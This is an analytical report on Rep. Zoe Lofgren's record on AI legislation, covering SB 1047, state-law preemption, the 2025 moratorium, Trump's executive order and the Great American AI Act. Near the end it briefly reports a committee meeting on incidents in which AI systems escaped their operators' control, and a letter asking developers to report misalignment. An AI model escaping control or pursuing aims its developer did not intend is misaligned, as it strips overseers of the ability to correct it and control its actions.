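Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, planned an amendment on measuring data centres' energy and water use, so that NIST could study the effects on nearby communities. She said that the majority "threatened to pull the bill" if she offered it, and she did not. Babin replied that he encouraged "robust debate" but that members should never assume the committee would adopt an idea just because someone had proposed it. He did not deny the threat in the reply Roll Call quoted.

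The complaint about young people is harder to judge. Democrats withdrew amendments on child safety assessments, age verification and screen time, perhaps under similar pressure. But the committee accepted an amendment of theirs on how AI in classrooms affects children, and it also accepted eight other Democratic amendments.

Committee approval only sends a bill to the full House. *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a tracker from the American Institute of Physics, lists the committee vote as the latest action on that bill. Any of the ten bills that has not become law when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

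### Lofgren's bill on telling people when they are dealing with AI

The day before the markup, Lofgren introduced the *Voluntary Consumer AI Disclosure Pilot Act* (H.R. 9439). It would give NIST a year to start a pilot programme on how companies might tell customers that they are talking to an AI system or viewing AI-generated content. The bill directs NIST to learn from existing consumer product labels. NIST would then support voluntary standards based on the results and report to Congress.

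In *Lofgren Introduces Legislation Aimed at Improving AI Labeling Practices* (Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren, 2026), Lofgren argued that people ignore or misunderstand "one-size-fits-all labels". A bank's customer service chatbot and a film with a few AI-generated shots might well need different labels, and a pilot could show which ones people notice.

At the markup, Lofgren offered a similar pilot as an amendment to the Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act (Lofgren 2026, *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute*), then withdrew it. LegiScan's *Voluntary Consumer AI Disclosure Pilot Act* (2026) lists the separate bill as awaiting action in the science committee, with no cosponsors. As chair, Lofgren could put the bill on the committee's agenda herself, but she would have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

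In 2024 Lofgren named misinformation and deepfakes among the harms that were already real, but her own bill on a closely related problem is also voluntary. Her preference for starting with voluntary standards therefore does not rest only on doubts about whether a harm exists.

### Whether agreed evaluations exist now

Much of Lofgren's case against SB 1047 rested on the lack of agreed tests for dangerous capabilities. Such tests need to measure, among other things, "uplift", the help a model gives someone beyond what they could manage without it. A model that repeats a textbook provides little uplift, while one that corrects a novice's mistakes at each step of making a toxin could provide a great deal.

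On 24 November 2026, CAISSI published its first public draft of guidance on measuring uplift, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). CAISSI is taking comments until 22 February 2027.

The center's partnership with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, has also produced its first benchmark, DualChem. It consists of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale kept the questions private so that models could not learn the answers in training. It tested about 30 leading models, which were right about half the time on average, and the best scored about 67 percent. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use.

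Officials can use DualChem to compare models and find weak safeguards, but they cannot tell from a score on written questions whether a novice could make a chemical weapon with a model's help. The benchmark also does not set a level at which a model becomes too dangerous to release, a judgement that SB 1047 would have required.

Lofgren was therefore right about the state of the science in 2024, and her description is still partly true. But the slow pace also weakens the case for waiting. More than two years after her letters, federal guidance on a basic measurement is still a first draft, while leading developers were already restricting their own models in 2025 based on imperfect tests.

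None of this work binds developers. The safety pact that Trump reached with leading AI companies in September 2026 is also voluntary, and ABC News reported in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance. A bill from Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would go further by requiring large developers to hire auditors certified by the center, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

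For now, NIST's guidance has the most legal weight in California, because SB 53 requires large developers to have frameworks that explain how they incorporate national standards. A company that promised in its framework to use NIST's method for measuring uplift could face a state penalty if it didn't.

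## Whether federal law should override state AI laws

Congress can override SB 53 through federal preemption. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law displaces any state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. Since 2025, Republicans in Congress and the White House have tried to use federal power to stop state AI laws without offering federal rules in exchange. Lofgren opposed these efforts, although in 2024 she had asked California to leave the subject to Congress. In June 2026, a bipartisan draft gave her a harder choice because it paired preemption with federal rules.

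### The case for leaving SB 1047 to Congress

In their letter of 19 August 2024, Lofgren and Eshoo wrote that they had "acted vigorously" to protect California's privacy laws and its exemptions under the Clean Air Act from federal preemption, despite intense opposition from industry and some in Congress. (The Clean Air Act generally stops states from setting their own emission standards for new cars, but lets California seek permission to set stricter ones.) On other subjects, they wrote, the federal interest is substantial and states should defer to Congress, and they included SB 1047's subject among these.

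They gave two main reasons. AI's reach is international, so the federal government will have to negotiate any rules that cross borders. The United States also leads China in AI, but that lead is "by no means guaranteed", and Congress must take care not to damage American innovation.

Neither reason shows that California had to wait. Federal officials can negotiate with other governments while a state requires safety tests, and SB 1047's final text did not apply where federal law preempted it, so California could have acted first without limiting what Congress could do. The point about China bears on how strict a rule should be, since a federal law with the same duties would have slowed American developers at least as much as a California law.

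Wiener had already answered the general argument for deference on 11 August, in his reply to Lofgren's first letter. Apart from banning TikTok, he wrote, Congress had not passed major technology legislation "since computers used floppy disks". He named data privacy, social media and net neutrality as subjects on which California had legislated because Congress had not. His claim about Congress overlooks research laws, including the 2020 AI statute that Lofgren helped write, but it reasonably describes Congress's record on rules for technology companies.

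According to MacKenzie, in *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*, Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote to Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House, and other California members of Congress who had asked Newsom to veto the bill. After the veto, the group asked them to pass the parts they liked. It pressed hardest for whistleblower protection, because restrictive non-disclosure agreements had kept AI companies' staff from telling federal officials about risks.

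Progress has been slow, and a year later a whistleblower bill from Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, was still pending. The closest federal counterpart to CalCompute is the National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing and data for researchers. The CREATE AI Act, one of the ten bills that Lofgren's committee approved in June 2026, would establish it permanently in law.

### The ten-year moratorium of 2025

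In May 2025, House Republicans added a moratorium to H.R. 1, the budget package they called the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The moratorium would have barred states and local governments from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years.

The ban was very broad. In a 5 June letter to Senate leaders, published in Office of Rep. Doris Matsui's *Matsui Leads CA Colleagues in Opposing AI Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill* (2025), California Democrats pointed out that it also covered "automated decision making systems", which arguably includes any computer processing. It would also have stopped a state from setting special conditions for AI it bought for its own schools. Republicans added an exception for laws with criminal penalties. The Democrats called this exception absurd because it would encourage states to use criminal law where a fine or a court order would do.

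The House passed the budget package on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. According to *Massachusetts Legislators Announce Opposition to Federal AI Regulation Moratorium*, from the Office of Sen. Mike Moore, all the Democrats and two Republicans voted against it, so Lofgren voted no. Her vote is weak evidence of her view of the moratorium, because it was on the whole package. Matsui's release does not name the colleagues who signed the June letter, so it does not show whether Lofgren signed. The Senate then removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1.

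Lofgren gave her own view on 18 September at a Judiciary subcommittee hearing, transcribed in the House Judiciary Committee's *AI at a Crossroads* (2025). She objected to the hearing's subtitle, a question about whether the country wanted a nationwide strategy or "Californication", and listed the state's economic achievements, including being home to 32 of the top 50 AI companies. She said she had been a critic of Wiener's bill, which in her view "overreached in the national security effort". She also thought the European Union was wrong to try to micromanage how AI systems work, and agreed with a witness that updating the existing laws for each field was more practical than sweeping new regulation.

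But she called it "problematic" to "simply preempt while we have nothing put together now". She said some matters belong to the states and others to the federal government. Setting national standards would fall largely to NIST, which she said the administration's cost-cutters had "eviscerated". She asked for the return of the House's bipartisan AI task force, which had not been re-established in the new Congress. According to Matsui's June letter, that task force had acknowledged the risks of a moratorium and recommended studying existing state and federal law instead.

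The subcommittee's Republican chair, Darrell Issa, had opened the hearing by warning of a "patchwork of conflicting State laws". After Lofgren spoke, he said he completely agreed that preemption without a solution would not be well received.

Another Democrat at the hearing, Hank Johnson of Georgia, argued that a moratorium could override common law (the law that judges develop case by case) as well as statutes, unless Congress explicitly protected common law. Parents who blamed a chatbot for a child's death might then have lost the right to sue for negligence, even in a state that had never passed an AI law.

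### President Trump's order of December 2025

Supporters of a moratorium tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill. On 26 November about 80 House Democrats wrote to congressional leaders opposing that plan and an executive order that Trump was reportedly preparing. The letter praised SB 53 as a "common-sense framework" (Office of Rep. Doris Matsui, 2025). Khanna and Bera signed it, though both had urged Newsom to veto SB 1047. Lofgren's name is not on it, but that may only mean she did not get round to signing.

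Congress dropped the provision from the defence bill, but Trump signed the order on 11 December. The order threatened states that regulate AI with lawsuits and the loss of federal funds. It also directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, according to *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy*, from the office of Sen. Mike Moore.

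Lofgren responded the same day in *Ranking Member Lofgren Slams Trump White House for Illegal Plan* (Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren, 2025). "This executive order is not lawful," she said, adding that if Trump wanted to deal with contradictory state laws, he could work with both parties in Congress to "debate and pass a federal standard".

Lofgren gave no legal argument for her charge that the order is illegal, but the charge is stronger against the threat to cut off funding than against the lawsuits. A president cannot cancel a state law by decree, but the Justice Department can ask a court to strike one down. The funding threat is more doubtful. According to the November letter's objection, Congress had authorised and appropriated those funds for purposes unrelated to AI, such as extending broadband.

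### The Great American AI Act

Two days before the order, Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, launched the House Democratic Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy to develop the party's policy during 2026. Its co-chairs are Ted Lieu of California, Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey and Valerie Foushee of North Carolina. Lofgren and Frank Pallone of New Jersey are ex officio co-chairs because they are the senior Democrats on the science committee and on Energy and Commerce, respectively, according to Route Fifty's *New House commission to scrutinize AI's impact on the economy* (2025).

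According to Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren's *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission on AI* (2025), the commission would develop expertise "in partnership with the innovation community", other stakeholders and the relevant committees. Lofgren said the commission would help Democrats keep up with the technology while Republicans were "largely MIA" on AI. Pallone said Congress should learn from state and local lawmakers rather than impose "blanket moratoriums".

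On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft intended to gather comments before a bill is formally introduced. It would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Unlike the 2025 moratorium, it also included federal rules. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) identifies the provisions on transparency and audits as key parts of the draft.

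The limit to development matters because of a distinction that Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, had explained at the September hearing. A company trains a model once for the whole country, so a state that regulates training changes the product that people in other states get. But when a state regulates how its own hospitals or schools use AI, it mainly affects its own residents.

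Two of the state laws that Matsui's June letter had defended show how this might work. One requires mental health platforms to tell users when they are talking to a chatbot. It regulates use, so a ban limited to development laws should not affect it. The other requires transparency about training data, which concerns development, so it would be at risk. California's SB 53 would probably be at risk too, since it regulates developers. SB 1047 would have been an even clearer case because it imposed duties before training began.

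The draft's supporters included Scott Peters, who had signed the August 2024 letter to Newsom with Lofgren. He called it "an encouraging first step" in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). Trahan and the other signers of the November 2025 letter against a moratorium had complained that there was no "meaningful federal alternative in place", and she evidently thought her own draft supplied one.

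Most of the Democrats who spoke up disagreed. On the day of the draft's release, Lieu, Foushee and Gottheimer (2026) wrote in *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* that it "does not meet the enormity of the moment" and that they did not support it as it stood. Their statement does not mention preemption, but the AFL-CIO (the main federation of American trade unions), the American Civil Liberties Union and Americans for Responsible Innovation all objected to it, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) reported that state leaders feared losing the power to deal with AI's worst effects.

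The draft also faced obstacles among Republicans. Steve Scalise, the House Republican leader, favoured preemption but wanted the Energy and Commerce Committee to produce the legislation. The White House had been sceptical of any approach that put strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

Lofgren's view of the draft, including its preemption clause, is unclear. Neither she nor Pallone is named on the co-chairs' statement, and Lieu told Roll Call that it represented only the commission, not the party's leadership or other members. Capitol Releases' *Zoe Lofgren*, an archive of her press releases, lists about two dozen between 29 May and 22 July 2026. Several are about AI, but none is about the draft. In September she introduced a fusion energy bill with Obernolte, and Trahan joined as a sponsor, so the dispute does not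 seem to have damaged their working relationship.

### Lofgren's plans for the new Congress

Lofgren announced her bid for the science committee chair on 4 November 2026, the morning after the election. Two weeks before the election, Daniel (2026) had described her in *Democrats Outline Priorities for Next Congress’ House Science Committee* as "poised to become chair" if her party won.

In House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Announces She Will Seek Chair of House Science Committee* (2026), Lofgren promised "first and foremost" to end what she called Trump's politicisation of science, and then to restore the federal science agencies. On AI, she said, "We need to build responsible regulations for AI while also fostering innovation." She did not say what the regulations should require or what should happen to state laws.

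Her committee's recent work gives a better idea of her concerns. House Science Committee Democrats' *Press Releases* record a bipartisan meeting on 15 September with OpenAI, Anthropic, the AI platform Hugging Face and METR, which evaluates AI models. They discussed recent incidents in which AI systems had escaped their operators' control. On 28 October the Democratic leaders of the House committees that deal with AI asked five leading developers to report to Congress within 48 hours any safety incidents and cases of misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend).

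The leaders' deadline is shorter than the 72 hours in the bill Lofgren opposed, although members of the minority cannot compel a company to answer their letter. The leaders also wrote that there was "no question now that Congress must act" to fill gaps in AI governance.

As chair, Lofgren would share authority over preemption with Pallone's Energy and Commerce Committee. The commission's plan will also matter. In June, Lieu promised Jeffries a framework by the end of 2026, in time for a Democratic majority.

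### Asking a state to wait and forbidding it to act

Lofgren can easily seem inconsistent because she told California to defer to Congress in 2024, then objected in 2025 when Republicans tried to force it to.

The accusation is mostly unfair. Lofgren's request left the decision with the state, and after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California was still free to pass SB 53 a year later. Under the moratorium, it could not have enforced that law until 2035. Her request also concerned only one bill, while the moratorium would have applied to almost every use of AI. And she had already said in 2024 that whether federal law should override state law depended on the subject, so she did not invent the distinction later to attack Republicans.

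At the September hearing, Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the Judiciary Committee, said it would have made no sense to wipe out state laws on child labour or pollution before Congress had passed national ones. Neil Richards, a law professor at Washington University, said he could think of no precedent for doing that.

The distinction is a weaker defence of what Lofgren asked for in 2024. Congress had no binding rules for frontier AI then either, and the federal bills she was backing were voluntary. If California had followed her advice indefinitely, its residents would have had no protection from either government against dangerous models, just as under a moratorium. Wiener's complaint about Congress applies here too. If it is wrong to stop states from regulating while Washington has "nothing put together", it is hard to see why a state should choose to wait for Congress.

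Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, told the hearing that some AI companies want preemption because they know they can stall Congress and then do as they please. Ross was talking about preemption imposed on states, but a company that can stall Congress benefits just as much when a state chooses to defer to Congress.

People who favour preemption can also challenge Lofgren's position. Her 2024 reasons for federal control (national reach and competition with China) are close to the ones Issa gave in 2025. At the hearing, Lieu gave a clear example of the practical problem. For the same model, one state might require no testing, another might require tests in 27 areas, and a third might require tests in 35. Richards, who opposed a broad ban, admitted that this would be very challenging for a company. If such conflicts do serious harm, they do it whether or not Congress has acted.

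Lofgren's position that Congress should pass a standard first is an argument against the moratorium and Trump's order, since neither included one. It does not help in judging a proposal like the Great American AI Act, which did. That requires knowing how strong the federal rules must be and whether states may go beyond them. Richards told the hearing that Congress can set a national standard and still let states adopt stronger ones. California's clean-air exemption, which Lofgren has defended, works roughly that way. Her 2024 argument that states should defer on frontier AI suggests a single national rule instead, and the "federal standard" she asked for in December 2025 could mean either approach.
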